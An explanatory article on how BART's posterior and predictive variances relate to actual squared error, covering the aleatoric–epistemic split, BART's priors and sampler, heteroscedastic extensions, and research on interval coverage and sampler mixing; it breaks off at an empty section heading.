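# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in regression: do the variances of Bayesian trees and Monte Carlo dropout track actual error?

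## What are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in regression, and how do they relate to squared error?

Regression means predicting a number from other measurements, such as a house's price from its size and age. The prediction can be wrong for two reasons. Houses of the same size and age sell for different prices, so even someone who knew the exact average price for such houses would be off by some amount on each sale. This is aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for dice. A model also has to estimate that average from a limited number of past sales, and the estimate may be wrong. This is epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge.

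Some methods give a variance with each prediction, which people interpret as aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty, or their sum. Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) add up many small decision trees, produce many versions of that sum, and compute the variance from the spread of the versions. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through a neural network many times, switching off random units each time, and computes the variance from the spread of the outputs. People usually want the variance to be large where the prediction is likely to be badly wrong and small where it is safe to rely on. How well it can do this depends on how the two uncertainties contribute to the error.

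### The squared error at one input

Let x stand for the inputs and y for the outcome, and suppose

y = f(x) + ε

where f(x) is the true average outcome at x, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ²(x). The noise is homoscedastic if σ² is the same at every input and heteroscedastic if it changes, as it would if expensive houses varied more in price than cheap ones. This noise variance is the aleatoric uncertainty at x. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, define the term in just this way, as the variance of the outcome given the input, and call all remaining uncertainty epistemic.

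Now take a model whose prediction at x is m(x), and average its squared error over many new outcomes at that same x. Since y − m(x) is the sum of f(x) − m(x) and ε,

E[(y − m(x))²] = (f(x) − m(x))² + 2(f(x) − m(x))·E[ε] + E[ε²]

The middle term is zero because the noise averages zero, which leaves

expected squared error = σ²(x) + (f(x) − m(x))²

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, call the second term the excess risk, the amount by which a predictor does worse than the best possible one, and propose it as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. It can't be computed directly because it contains f(x), which is unknown.

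If we fitted the same kind of model to many fresh datasets, the average of the second term, (f(x) − m(x))², would equal the squared bias plus the variance of the predictions at x. The bias is the distance from the average prediction to f(x). It arises when a model is too rigid to follow f, and also from the priors and penalties that stop a flexible model from fitting noise. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, stress the latter source, noting that a neural network that could in principle represent f can still be systematically off after training on finite data. They count both bias and variance as epistemic, since more data or a better model would reduce them.

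### What a Bayesian model puts in place of the unknown term

A Bayesian analysis represents uncertainty about the unknown function f with a probability distribution over candidate functions. The modeller starts from a prior, which gives every candidate a weight before any data are seen. The posterior then gives each candidate a new weight, proportional to its prior weight times the probability of the observed outcomes under that candidate. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, interpret the shape of the posterior as the learner's state of knowledge, with a sharp peak meaning little uncertainty about the function.

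In practice software draws a sample of functions from the posterior, perhaps a thousand. Each has a value at x. The mean of these values serves as the prediction m(x), and their variance is the posterior variance. A rule of probability called the law of total variance then gives the variance of a new outcome:

Var(y | x) = E[σ²(x)] + Var(f(x))

The first term on the right is the noise variance averaged over the posterior draws, the second is the posterior variance, and their sum is the predictive variance. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) used the law of total variance to split the predictive variance of a Bayesian neural network into an aleatoric and an epistemic part.

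The predictive variance has the same form as the squared-error identity, but it uses an estimate of the noise variance and replaces (f(x) − m(x))² with the posterior variance. Separating the two terms requires the individual draws, because a noise variance of 0.5 with a posterior variance of 0.04 gives the same total as the reverse.

A credible interval is a range that contains, say, 95% of the posterior draws of f(x). A prediction interval is a range for the new outcome y, and it is wider because it also accounts for noise.

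Averaged over many problems, the squared error of the posterior mean equals the posterior variance if the true function is drawn at random from the prior, the noise behaves as the model assumes, and the software computes the posterior exactly. The law of total variance needs none of these conditions. It holds for any collection of functions, including one unrelated to the truth, so the aleatoric and epistemic parts always add up to the total variance.

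These conditions do not always hold. If we fit straight lines to a curved relationship, the posterior narrows around the best straight line as data accumulate, so its variance approaches zero while the error remains. Lahlou and colleagues cite a theorem that credible intervals from a wrong model can contain the truth too often or too rarely. A prior that favours smoother functions than the real one causes a similar problem until there are enough data to outweigh it. Exact inference is also rare with neural networks. Depeweg and colleagues had to approximate the posterior, and their split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depended on the approximation. One setting of their method agreed well with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling technique that they treat as the gold standard, but other settings, including the widely used variational Bayes, did not.

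Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, reach the same conclusion from decision theory. Under squared-error loss, the best single-number prediction is the mean of one's beliefs about the outcome, and the expected loss is the variance of those beliefs. A model's predictive variance is therefore the squared error implied by its own beliefs, though the derivation doesn't guarantee that those beliefs are accurate.

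### One input worked through

In a hypothetical example, the true value f(x) at an input is 3.0, the model predicts 2.6, and the noise variance is 0.5. The model estimates the noise variance exactly, and its posterior variance is 0.04.

| | Noise | Function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual expected squared error | 0.50 | (3.0 − 2.6)² = 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Model's predictive variance | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

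The total is too low by 0.12, or 18%. The part that concerns the function is too low by a factor of four.

With a posterior standard deviation of 0.2, even a perfectly specified model with a normal posterior will be off by 0.4 or more about one time in twenty, so a single miss of this size is not strong evidence against the model. But suppose the model misses by 0.4 because it smooths off a peak in f. Then a refit to fresh data will again predict about 2.6, with the draws clustered around that value, and their spread will not reflect the distance to 3.0. This gap is bias, which the posterior variance does not include. Experiments with neural networks show the same omission.

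With a normal posterior, the 95% credible interval runs from 2.21 to 2.99 and just misses the true mean. The 95% prediction interval runs from 1.16 to 4.04 and, if the noise is normal, contains about 92% of new outcomes. Few people would notice this three-point shortfall, which is small because the noise is much larger than the bias.

An interval's coverage is the share of cases in which it contains the quantity it is meant to contain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish marginal coverage, which averages over all inputs, from conditional coverage, which must hold at each input. Good marginal coverage doesn't guarantee good conditional coverage. For example, intervals that contain every outcome in the easy half of the data and 80% in the hard half have a marginal coverage of 90%.

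Coverage applies to intervals, while the variances themselves can be judged on calibration and ranking. Variances are calibrated if they match the average squared error, so that inputs with a stated variance of 0.54 have an average squared error of 0.54. They rank inputs correctly if those with larger stated variances have larger errors. Suppose the posterior variances at three inputs are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, and the squared errors are 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64. The ranking is perfect, but each squared error is four times the stated variance. Whether variances "track" the error therefore depends on the standard used, since they may meet one and fail the other.

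### The dispute over the split

Everything so far takes the inputs as given. The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which inputs are recorded, and objections to it start there. Suppose half the houses have a renovated kitchen, which raises the price by 0.6 in the units of the example, while an old kitchen lowers it by 0.6. If nobody recorded the kitchens, they add 0.36 to the noise variance. If the rest of the noise has variance 0.14, the noise variance with only size and age as inputs is 0.5, as above. Recording the kitchens lowers the aleatoric part to 0.14, though nothing about the houses has changed. The epistemic part goes up, because the model now has one more effect to learn from the same number of sales. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe this trade in general terms. Gruber and colleagues use the example of a die roll, a textbook case of pure chance that becomes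 predictable once someone measures the die's starting position and every rotation.

*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), written for engineers, calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) similarly defines aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible within the chosen modelling framework. The squared-error identity still holds under these definitions, because σ²(x) is a definite number once the input variables are chosen. "Irreducible" then means irreducible with those inputs.

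Error from bias is harder to classify. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a review from the 2025 blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, describes nine schools of thought, some of which contradict each other. In one, aleatoric uncertainty is the error that the best model of the chosen class would still make with infinite data. In another, it is only the variance of the outcome at each input. If the model in the worked example is too rigid to predict more than 2.6, aleatoric uncertainty is 0.66 under the first definition and 0.5 under the second, with the other 0.16 counted as epistemic. The second definition is better for anyone who cares about error, because a more flexible model would remove the 0.16.

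Epistemic uncertainty also has competing formulas. Bickford Smith and colleagues find that researchers measure it with variances, densities of the training data, and mutual information, which is large when the candidate models disagree about the outcome. Such measures can conflict even in a simple case. The ICLR Blogposts review gives the example of a learner that has narrowed a coin's chance of heads down to either 0 or 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum if measured by disagreement, since the two remaining candidates could not differ more, but close to the minimum if measured by the number of candidates left.

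Young (2026) proves, in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data removes, is inconsistent with the mutual-information measure. The proof uses a case with two possible inputs. All the training data come from the first, where the outcome is a fair coin flip. At the second, the outcome equals a hidden bit, and data from the first input give no information about it. The measure therefore classes the uncertainty at the second input as entirely epistemic, even though more data from the first input never reduce it. A single observation at the second input removes it all. In a regression version built on Gaussian processes, more data of the kind already collected even raise the epistemic term. Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one can collect, and the number of observations alone is a poor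 guide.

Separating the two is still useful in practice. The source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to predict right now, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede, but it does matter to someone who can postpone the decision or gather data. *JUCAL* (2026) advises collecting more labelled samples where epistemic uncertainty dominates, and looking for further features to measure on each sample where aleatoric uncertainty dominates. At the worked input, the noise variance of 0.5 is larger than both the model's epistemic variance, 0.04, and the true value, 0.16, so looking for more features is the right choice even though the model's figure is four times too small. If the noise variance were 0.1, the same underestimate would lead to the wrong choice, because 0.1 is larger than 0.04 but smaller than 0.16.

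Depeweg and colleagues tested the idea on three artificial problems, adding data over 150 rounds. They chose new points either by total uncertainty or by the epistemic part alone, measured with entropy instead of variance. They compared the two rules by final test log-likelihood, a score for probabilistic predictions on which higher is better. On a problem with heteroscedastic noise, the epistemic rule scored −1.79 and the total rule −1.92. On a simulated control task the gap was wider, 1.18 against 0.57. On the third problem the rules scored almost the same, −2.04 and −2.06, because epistemic and total uncertainty rose in the same places.

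Bickford Smith and colleagues want the field to stop using the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", but they grant that separating uncertainty caused by a lack of data from uncertainty with other causes is clearly useful when seeking new data. In their experiments, the mutual-information score was often a poor estimate of how far a model's uncertainty would eventually fall, yet choosing data by this score still worked better than choosing by total uncertainty. They suggest this is because the score tracks the short-run gain in knowledge about the parameters more closely than the long-run gain in the predictions, and someone picking the next few measurements needs only the short-run gain.

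## How does BART produce a variance, and what does each part of it mean?

A regression tree predicts a number from a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. For a house, the first question might be whether the floor area is at most 120 square metres, and the next whether the house is older than 30 years. Each sequence of answers leads to a leaf, which holds the number the tree predicts for every house that reaches it. The predictions are therefore constant within each leaf and jump at the boundaries between leaves.

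One tree gives a crude fit, so BART adds up many. Chipman, George and McCulloch (2008), in *BART*, wrote the model as

y = g₁(x) + g₂(x) + … + g_m(x) + ε, with ε normal, mean 0 and variance σ²

where each g is one tree and m is the number of trees. The sum of the trees plays the role of f(x), and σ² is the noise variance. A tree that splits only on area adds an effect of area alone, while one that splits on area and age can add an interaction between them. The noise variance has no x in it, so the original model is homoscedastic.

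### The priors

Two hundred unrestricted trees could fit the training data exactly, including the noise. The priors prevent this by keeping each tree small and each leaf value close to zero.

Under the first prior, which governs the shape of a tree, a node at depth d splits with probability 0.95(1 + d)⁻². This is 0.95 for the root, 0.24 for the nodes directly below it and 0.11 for the next level. A tree has exactly two leaves if the root splits and neither of its children does, which has probability 0.95 × 0.76² ≈ 0.55. Three leaves have probability 0.28, four have 0.09, and five or more have 0.03. Larger trees can still appear if the data support them, and Chipman and colleagues found trees with 17 leaves when they fitted a single-tree model to a simulated dataset. Each available input is equally likely to be chosen for a split, as is each available cut point.

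The second prior is on the leaf values. BART first rescales the outcome so that the observed values run from −0.5 to 0.5. Each leaf value then has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5/(k√m), where m is the number of trees (200 by default) and k is a setting (2 by default). With these defaults, the standard deviation is about 0.0177. Since f(x) is the sum of 200 independent leaf values, its prior variance is 200 × 0.0177² ≈ 0.0625, and its prior standard deviation is 0.25. The observed range therefore extends two standard deviations either side of zero, and the prior gives f(x) about a 95% chance of lying inside it. Dividing by √m keeps this probability the same for any number of trees.

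If the observed house prices run from 100,000 to 500,000, f(x) has a prior standard deviation of 100,000 at every input. The data reduce this prior uncertainty to give the posterior variance. Raising k from 2 to 3 lowers the prior standard deviation to about 67,000.

The third prior gives the noise variance an inverse chi-squared distribution, σ² = νλ/χ²_ν, with ν = 3 by default. The software sets λ by fitting an ordinary linear regression and choosing the value that gives σ a 90% prior chance of being below σ̂, the standard deviation of the regression's residuals. It uses σ̂ this way because a sum of trees should usually fit better than a linear model. For ν = 3, λ ≈ 0.195σ̂² and the prior median of σ is about half of σ̂.

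Chipman and colleagues concede that using the outcomes to set the priors is not strictly Bayesian, but they cared more about avoiding priors that conflict badly with the data. Later software uses different defaults. The R package bartMachine uses 50 trees because Kapelner and Bleich (2013) found that 50 often predicted about as well as 200 and ran much faster. *Stochastic Tree Ensembles (XBART and BART) for Supervised Learning and Causal Inference* (Herren, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), the manual for the StochTree package, gives a default under which f(x) has a prior standard deviation equal to one standard deviation of the outcome. A sample of 100 normal outcomes spans about five standard deviations, so the original default would make it about 1.25 standard deviations, which is close to StochTree's default.

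### How the sampler works

There are far too many possible sets of trees to list, so BART samples from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method makes small random changes to the current set of trees, with rules that make it visit each set in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run. The chain starts with m single-leaf trees. Each iteration goes as follows.

1. Take the first tree and subtract the predictions of all the other trees from the outcomes. What is left is the partial residual, the part of the outcomes that this tree has to explain.
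2. Propose a small change to the tree: split a leaf in two (probability 0.25), remove a pair of leaves (0.25), change a splitting rule (0.40), or swap the rules of a parent node and its child (0.10).
3. Accept or reject the change. The sampler computes how probable the partial residuals are under the new tree and under the old one, and multiplies the ratio by two others, one for the tree priors and one that corrects for how often the sampler proposes each move and its reverse. If the product is at least 1 the change goes through, and otherwise it goes through with a probability equal to the product.
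4. Redraw the tree's leaf values from their posterior given the partial residuals.
5. Do the same for every other tree in turn, and then redraw σ² from its posterior given the residuals of the full sum.

Kapelner and Bleich count 2m + 1 draws per iteration, two for each of the m trees and one for the noise variance, so a model with 200 trees needs 401 draws per iteration.

Step 4 is a standard calculation with normal distributions. If a leaf contains n observations with average partial residual r, and the leaf prior has variance τ², the new leaf value comes from a normal distribution with

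variance = 1/(1/τ² + n/σ²) and mean = r × (n/σ²)/(1/τ² + n/σ²)

For a leaf with 20 observations and a noise standard deviation of 0.1 on the rescaled outcome, n/σ² is 2,000. With 200 trees, 1/τ² is 3,200. The posterior for the leaf value then has a mean of 38% of the average residual and a standard deviation of 0.014, so each tree fits only part of what the other trees leave unexplained. Chipman and colleagues compare the process to sculpting a figure by adding and removing small dabs of clay.

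Step 5 draws a new noise variance, σ², from a distribution centred, in a large dataset, near the average squared residual of the current sum of trees. The draw uses only the size of the residuals, so σ² also includes any part of the true function that the trees miss. Chipman and colleagues showed this with 100 simulated observations whose true σ was 1. The outcome depended on five of the ten inputs, and part of that relationship was curved. With 200 trees, the draws of σ varied around 1. With a single tree they stayed well above 1, because one tree could not fit the function and the misfit added to σ.

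The first few hundred iterations still reflect the starting point, so analysts discard them as burn-in. By default, bartMachine discards 250 and keeps 1,000. Herren and colleagues list a default of only 100 kept draws for StochTree, which skips burn-in. It starts the chain from the output of a faster algorithm that regrows each tree from the root. A variance computed from 100 independent draws has a standard error of about 14% of its value. Successive draws are correlated, which makes the error larger, so a higher setting is better for anyone who wants the variance as well as the prediction. A chain that moves too slowly between sets of trees can also worsen the coverage of the intervals.

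### From draws to variances

Each kept iteration provides one complete sum of trees and one noise variance. The table shows five invented draws at a single input x. The last column gives an outcome simulated for each draw from a normal distribution with that draw's f(x) as its mean and σ² as its variance.

| Draw | f(x) | σ² | Simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.46 | 2.64 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.54 | 1.62 |
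| 3 | 2.6 | 0.50 | 2.81 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 0.44 | 3.43 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 0.56 | 2.45 |

The prediction is the mean of the f(x) column, 2.6. The posterior variance is the average squared distance from that mean, (0.09 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.09)/5 = 0.04. The mean of the σ² column is 0.50, and the predictive variance is the sum of the two, 0.54. These figures match the model in the worked example above, where the true f(x) was 3.0. Five draws are far too few in practice, but the arithmetic is the same with more.

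Credible intervals and prediction intervals use different columns. In bartMachine, a credible interval consists of quantiles of the f(x) draws, so with 1,000 draws the 95% interval runs roughly from the 25th smallest value to the 25th largest (Kapelner and Bleich, help page *Calculate Credible Intervals*). For a prediction interval, bartMachine simulates outcomes as in the last column, pools them over all the draws, and takes quantiles of the pool (Kapelner and Bleich, *Calculate Prediction Intervals*).

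The columns are easy to mix up because some functions return draws of f(x) and others return simulated outcomes, whose variance is the predictive variance. An analyst who takes the predictive variance for epistemic uncertainty in this example would report about 0.54 instead of 0.04. The opposite mistake is to expect 95% credible intervals for f(x) to contain 95% of observed outcomes. Kapelner and Bleich plot credible intervals against observed car prices and warn that the intervals should not contain 95% of the prices, because the prices include noise.

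### What the posterior variance depends on

A simplified case shows where the 0.04 comes from. Suppose that the trees keep the same structure in every draw, and that in all 200 trees the leaf containing x holds the same 20 observations. The noise standard deviation is again 0.1 on the rescaled outcome. Then f(x) is a single unknown number with prior variance 0.0625 and 20 noisy measurements, and its posterior variance is

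1/(1/0.0625 + 20/0.01) = 1/2016 ≈ 0.0005

The standard deviation is 0.022, almost exactly the standard error of a mean of 20 measurements, 0.1/√20. In a real fit, the trees split the data in different places, so observations further from x also contribute. The tree structure also changes between draws, which adds variance. The variance still depends mainly on the amount of data near x, the noise variance, and the prior.

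The residuals near x affect the posterior variance there only through their influence on where the trees split and through σ², which is estimated from the whole dataset. A smoothed-off peak like the one in the earlier example therefore raises σ² slightly for every prediction and leaves the posterior variance at x almost unchanged.

The same case shows why one has to add up the trees before computing a variance. Each tree's leaf value at x keeps a standard deviation of nearly 0.018, about what the prior gave it, because the data determine only the total. If the 200 leaf values varied independently, their sum would have a variance of about 0.06. The true variance is less than a hundredth of that, because a high value in one tree goes with lower values in others. Uncertainty about f(x) is therefore measured by the spread of the totals across draws, not by the spread across the trees within one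 draw.

Chipman and colleagues report that BART's intervals widen at inputs far from the training data. When they kept 100 observations and raised the number of inputs to 20, 100 and 1,000, the estimates at new points moved towards the centre and the intervals widened. But the posterior variance stops growing at the edge of the data, although the real uncertainty about f does not. The available cut points come from the observed values, so no tree can split on size beyond the largest house in the dataset. If that house has 250 square metres, BART gives an otherwise identical house of 400 square metres the same leaf values in every draw, and so the same posterior variance.

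### What the noise variance is worth on real data

The true σ² is unknown for real data, but we can compare the estimate with the error on new cases. Kapelner and Bleich predict the logarithm of price for 160 cars. Linear regression gives a residual variance of 0.014, and BART's σ² draws average 0.0079. In ten-fold cross-validation, where the model predicts each tenth of the cars after training on the rest, the average squared error is 0.030, nearly four times BART's noise estimate.

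If 0.0079 is the true noise variance, the other 0.022 is error in the estimated function, and the posterior variance would have to average about 0.022 for the predictive variance to match the real error. If 0.0079 is too low, some of the 0.022 is noise. The cross-validated error can't distinguish the two cases because it measures only the sum of noise and function error. In either case, σ² alone would be far too low as an estimate of the expected squared error. The model's residuals also narrowly failed a test of normality (p = 0.046), and Kapelner and Bleich advise caution with intervals that depend on normal noise.

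### Letting the noise vary with the input

A single σ² cannot describe house prices that vary more among expensive houses. Bleich and Kapelner (2014), in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees With Parametric Models of Heteroskedasticity*, made the logarithm of the noise variance a linear function of inputs chosen by the analyst. They tested this on 250 simulated points with y = 100x plus noise of variance e^(7x), which rises from 1 at x = 0 to about 1,100 at x = 1. Ordinary BART gave 90% prediction intervals of constant width, too wide at low x and too narrow at high x, while their model's intervals widened with the noise. On data with constant noise, the two models gave virtually identical results.

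Bleich and Kapelner deliberately kept the variance model simple. They argue that if the mean and variance models are both very flexible, the algorithm may have trouble separating signal from noise.

Pratola, Chipman and colleagues (2018), in *Heteroscedastic BART Via Multiplicative Regression Trees*, took the more flexible route. They keep the sum of trees for the mean and add a second set of trees for the variance, whose leaf values multiply:

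s²(x) = h₁(x) × h₂(x) × … × h_m′(x)

Here s²(x) is the noise variance at x, and m′, the number of variance trees, is 40 by default. Each leaf holds a positive multiplier. With three variance trees, a house that reaches leaves of 0.5, 1.2 and 1.5 has a noise variance of 0.5 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 0.9. Because the multipliers are positive, the variance is too. With an inverse chi-squared prior on the multipliers, the sampler can update the variance trees in the same two steps as the mean trees. flexBART, another R package, instead models the logarithm of the noise standard deviation as a sum of trees with normal priors. The two-step update doesn't work for that model, so flexBART updates a tree's structure and leaf values together.

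The sampler updates each variance tree and its multipliers using the squared residuals from the mean fit, divided by the product of the other variance trees. When it updates the mean trees, it weights each observation in proportion to 1/s²(x). Suppose a leaf contains two observations with partial residuals 0.1 and 0.5 and noise variances 0.01 and 0.25. Their weights are 100 and 4, so the weighted average is 0.115, compared with a plain average of 0.3, and the noisy observation has little effect on the fit. Each draw gives an f(x) and an s²(x) for every input, and one computes the variances as in the table above, with s²(x) in the σ² column.

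Pratola and colleagues derive the prior for the multipliers from the one for constant noise, so the analyst only has to consider one overall noise level. For a dataset of used-car prices, they started from ν = 10 and λ = 26,000². The conversion takes the 40th root of λ, which gives each multiplier a scale of 1.66. It also increases ν to 360, which keeps each multiplier close to that scale.

The more difficult setting is k, which controls the leaf values of the mean trees. When the noise can vary freely, the same scatter of points may reflect a wiggle in f or a patch of high noise. A large k favours a smooth mean with more variation in the noise, and a small k favours a complicated mean with steadier noise. Pratola and colleagues prefer a default of 5 or 10 to the usual 2. They recommend choosing k carefully for each dataset, and not by squared error alone, because it measures only how well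 the mean fits. Raising k from 2 to 5 lowers the prior standard deviation of f(x) from 0.25 to 0.1 of the outcome's range. The division of the total variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts therefore depends partly on a setting that the analyst picks.

Pratola and colleagues tested heteroscedastic BART on 500 simulated points with f(x) = 4x² and a noise standard deviation of 0.2e^(2x), which grows from 0.2 to about 1.5 as x goes from 0 to 1. The noise variance averages 0.54 over this range, so a constant-noise model should settle near a standard deviation of 0.73, which is more than three times too large at x = 0 and half the true value at x = 1. They then simulated a second dataset and recorded each outcome's percentile within the model's predictive distribution. If the predictive distributions are right, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The percentiles were evenly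 spread for heteroscedastic BART but clearly uneven for ordinary BART.

### StochTree and the motorcycle data

Analysts can now fit such models without writing their own sampler. *StochTree* (Herren, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) presents a package for R and Python that models the noise variance as σ₀² × exp(h(x)), where h is a sum of trees. The exponential of a sum is a product, so this has the same form as the model of Pratola and colleagues. The variance trees follow Jared Murray's design in *Log-Linear Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for Multinomial Logistic and Count Regression Models* (2017). According to Herren and colleagues, the R package BART also offers variance trees, but bartMachine does not.

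According to the StochTree manual by Herren and colleagues, the main function uses zero variance trees by default, so it estimates one noise variance for all inputs unless the user changes this setting. Pratola and colleagues suggest a plot for checking whether a single variance is good enough. It shows the posterior interval for s(x) at every observation, ordered by the estimated s(x), with a horizontal line at the σ from ordinary BART. If many of the intervals lie entirely above or below the line, the noise varies with the input.

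A standard test case consists of 133 accelerometer readings from the helmets of riders in simulated motorcycle crashes, with time since impact as the only input. The readings hardly vary at first, scatter widely in the middle, and settle down towards the end. Bleich and Kapelner fitted both ordinary BART and their own model, which allows the noise to change over time. Ordinary BART's 90% prediction intervals were much too wide at early and late times and perhaps too narrow in between. The intervals from their own model were narrow, then wide, then narrow again. To get this, they had to specify the log variance as a quadratic function of time, a form they chose after looking at a scatterplot.

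Herren and colleagues fitted the same data with 20 variance trees, without having to specify the shape of the variance. They required at least 20 readings in each leaf, so no variance tree could have more than six leaves, which limits how closely the variance can follow a few stray readings. Their constant-noise model again gave intervals that were too wide, this time below about 15 milliseconds, and the variance trees removed the problem. Both comparisons rely on plots because nobody knows the true noise variance in these crashes, but the change in scatter is large enough to see without a formal test.

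The four methods that Bleich and Kapelner compared gave similar mean curves, so their squared prediction errors would have differed little, even though ordinary BART's intervals were much too wide for the first and last readings.

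## Do BART's intervals contain the true function as often as they claim?

A 95% credible interval is built to contain 95% of the sampler's draws of f(x), but it may contain the true f(x) less often, for two reasons. The posterior may be too narrow or centred in the wrong place because the prior or the noise model doesn't suit the data. Or the sampler may have explored only a small part of a sound posterior, so its draws vary too little. Better sampling fixes only the second problem. Checking how often intervals contain f(x) requires knowing f, so the evidence comes mostly from simulations.

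### When the trees stop changing

Pratola (2013), in *Efficient Metropolis-Hastings Proposal Mechanisms for Bayesian Regression Tree Models*, produced a clear case of bad sampling by fitting a 200-tree model to 5,000 noisy observations of the Friedman function, a standard test function. At first the sampler used only birth and death moves, which split a leaf or remove a pair of leaves. Pratola then added three more moves. A rotation moves a splitting rule above its parent's and rearranges the branches below to match. A perturb move shifts a cut point within the range the rest of the tree allows. A change-of-variable move replaces the input in a splitting rule with another, usually a correlated one.

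| Moves | Noise variance | Proposals accepted | Coverage of 90% credible intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth and death | 1 | 18% | 81% |
| Birth and death | 0.1 | 4% | 53% |
| Birth, death and rotation | 0.1 | 25% | 96% |
| All of the above, plus perturb and change-of-variable | 0.1 | 65% | 92% |

The last three rows use the same model and the same data, so the sampler caused the drop to 53%.

Cleaner data gave worse intervals because the sampler rarely changes the trees when the noise is low. If removing a split would raise the sum of squared residuals by 2, then, ignoring the priors, the smaller tree is e^(−2/(2σ²)) times as probable as the current one, where σ² is the noise variance. This ratio is 0.37 when σ² is 1 and 0.00005 when it is 0.1. Once the trees fit well, the sampler therefore rejects almost every removal.

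The law of total variance shows what a frozen sampler leaves out:

Var(f(x)) = E[Var(f(x) | trees)] + Var(E[f(x) | trees])

The first term is the spread of the leaf values for a given set of trees, and the second is the disagreement between different sets of trees. The sampler redraws the leaf values at every iteration, so it still captures the first term when the trees are frozen, but the second is then zero. Pratola estimates that the leaf values accounted for only about half of the true uncertainty. This fits the 53% if "half" refers to the standard deviation, because when errors are normal and centred on zero, a 90% interval covers 53% if its standard deviation is 44% of the right size. The variance is then about a fifth of what it should be.

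The missing term can be far larger. Pratola also fitted a single tree to 300 observations in which the first input was low whenever the third was high, and high whenever the third was low. Either input could therefore explain the same jump in the outcome. The sampler settled on a tree that ignored the third input and then accepted no further moves. For a new case in which all three inputs are low, a tree that uses the first input predicts 1, and an equally good tree that uses the third predicts 5. If the two trees had equal posterior weight, the posterior variance would be 4. The tree the sampler settled on gives a variance of 0.0025, because its leaf has 100 observations with noise variance 0.25.

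Coverage was also low in other simulations, though they don't isolate the cause as well. On a simulated problem in *GS-BART* (2025), standard BART's 95% credible intervals had 64% coverage, compared with 92% for a variant with a different sampler. The variant also splits the data differently, so the sampler may not explain the whole difference. But the variant had better coverage on the Friedman function too, where both methods used the same cut points. In *VCBART* (2020), a model whose regression coefficients are sums of trees, the 95% intervals for most coefficients had coverage closer to 85%.

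### Different trees, same function

Chains can get stuck for a very long time. Ronen, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixing Time Lower Bound for a Simplified Version of BART*, analysed a single tree with birth and death moves only. They studied the mixing time, the number of iterations until the chain's distribution is close to the posterior from even the worst starting point. They proved that, with high probability, it is at least

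exp(n × Var(f) / (2 × noise variance) − smaller terms)

where n is the number of observations and Var(f) is the variance of the true function across inputs. If Var(f) equals the noise variance and n is 100, the leading term is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹ iterations. Doubling the data squares it.

The bottleneck is the root split. With only birth and death moves, the chain must remove every split, leaving a single leaf, before it can choose a new root split. A single-leaf tree predicts the same value everywhere, so with more data it becomes less probable relative to a tree that fits. Ronen and colleagues also ran a single tree with the full set of moves on four real datasets. With all the data, the root split changed in less than 0.2% of iterations, and different chains kept different inputs at the root.

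Reviewers of this work objected that a stuck tree may be harmless. A tree that splits on area and then on age can sort houses into the same groups as a tree that splits on age and then on area, so a chain that never switches between the two still makes the same predictions. The objection does not cover Pratola's three-input example, in which the trees agree on the training data but not on new cases. The bound also assumes the worst starting point, whereas BART always starts from single-leaf trees.

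In *On the Computational Efficiency of Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, Tan, Ronen and colleagues (2026) accept the objection and treat trees that encode the same function as equally good. They consider the sets of trees that can represent the true function exactly with the fewest free parameters, and prove that the posterior concentrates on these sets as n grows. They then ask how long the sampler takes to reach one of them from its usual start, which they call the hitting time.

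Their main result concerns additive functions, which are sums of separate effects of single inputs. If the model has no more trees than the function has components, the expected hitting time grows at least as fast as √n. The proof uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty of log n per free parameter to a measure of misfit. A set of trees has a posterior probability roughly proportional to e^(−BIC/2). The chain can reach a set with more leaves than it needs, for example 13 where 8 would do. To leave, it must pass through sets whose BIC is higher by about log n, so their posterior probability is about e^(−½ log n) = 1/√n times as large, or 1/100 with 10,000 observations.

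This is much milder than an exponential bound, and for BART's default of 200 trees it applies only to functions with at least 200 components. When the number of trees is much larger than the number of components, Tan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the mixing time that doesn't grow with n. The wasteful trees can still represent the true function, so the theorem doesn't imply poor coverage, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

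Another of their theorems is more worrying for intervals. Suppose f(x) = x₁x₂, where each input is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Neither input alone helps predict the outcome, so a first split on either one adds a penalty without improving the fit. If the sampler can't change existing splitting rules, it needs on the order of √n iterations to find the interaction, however many trees it has. Until then, every draw omits the interaction, and the spread of the draws doesn't include the resulting error.

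### More trees, a higher temperature or more chains

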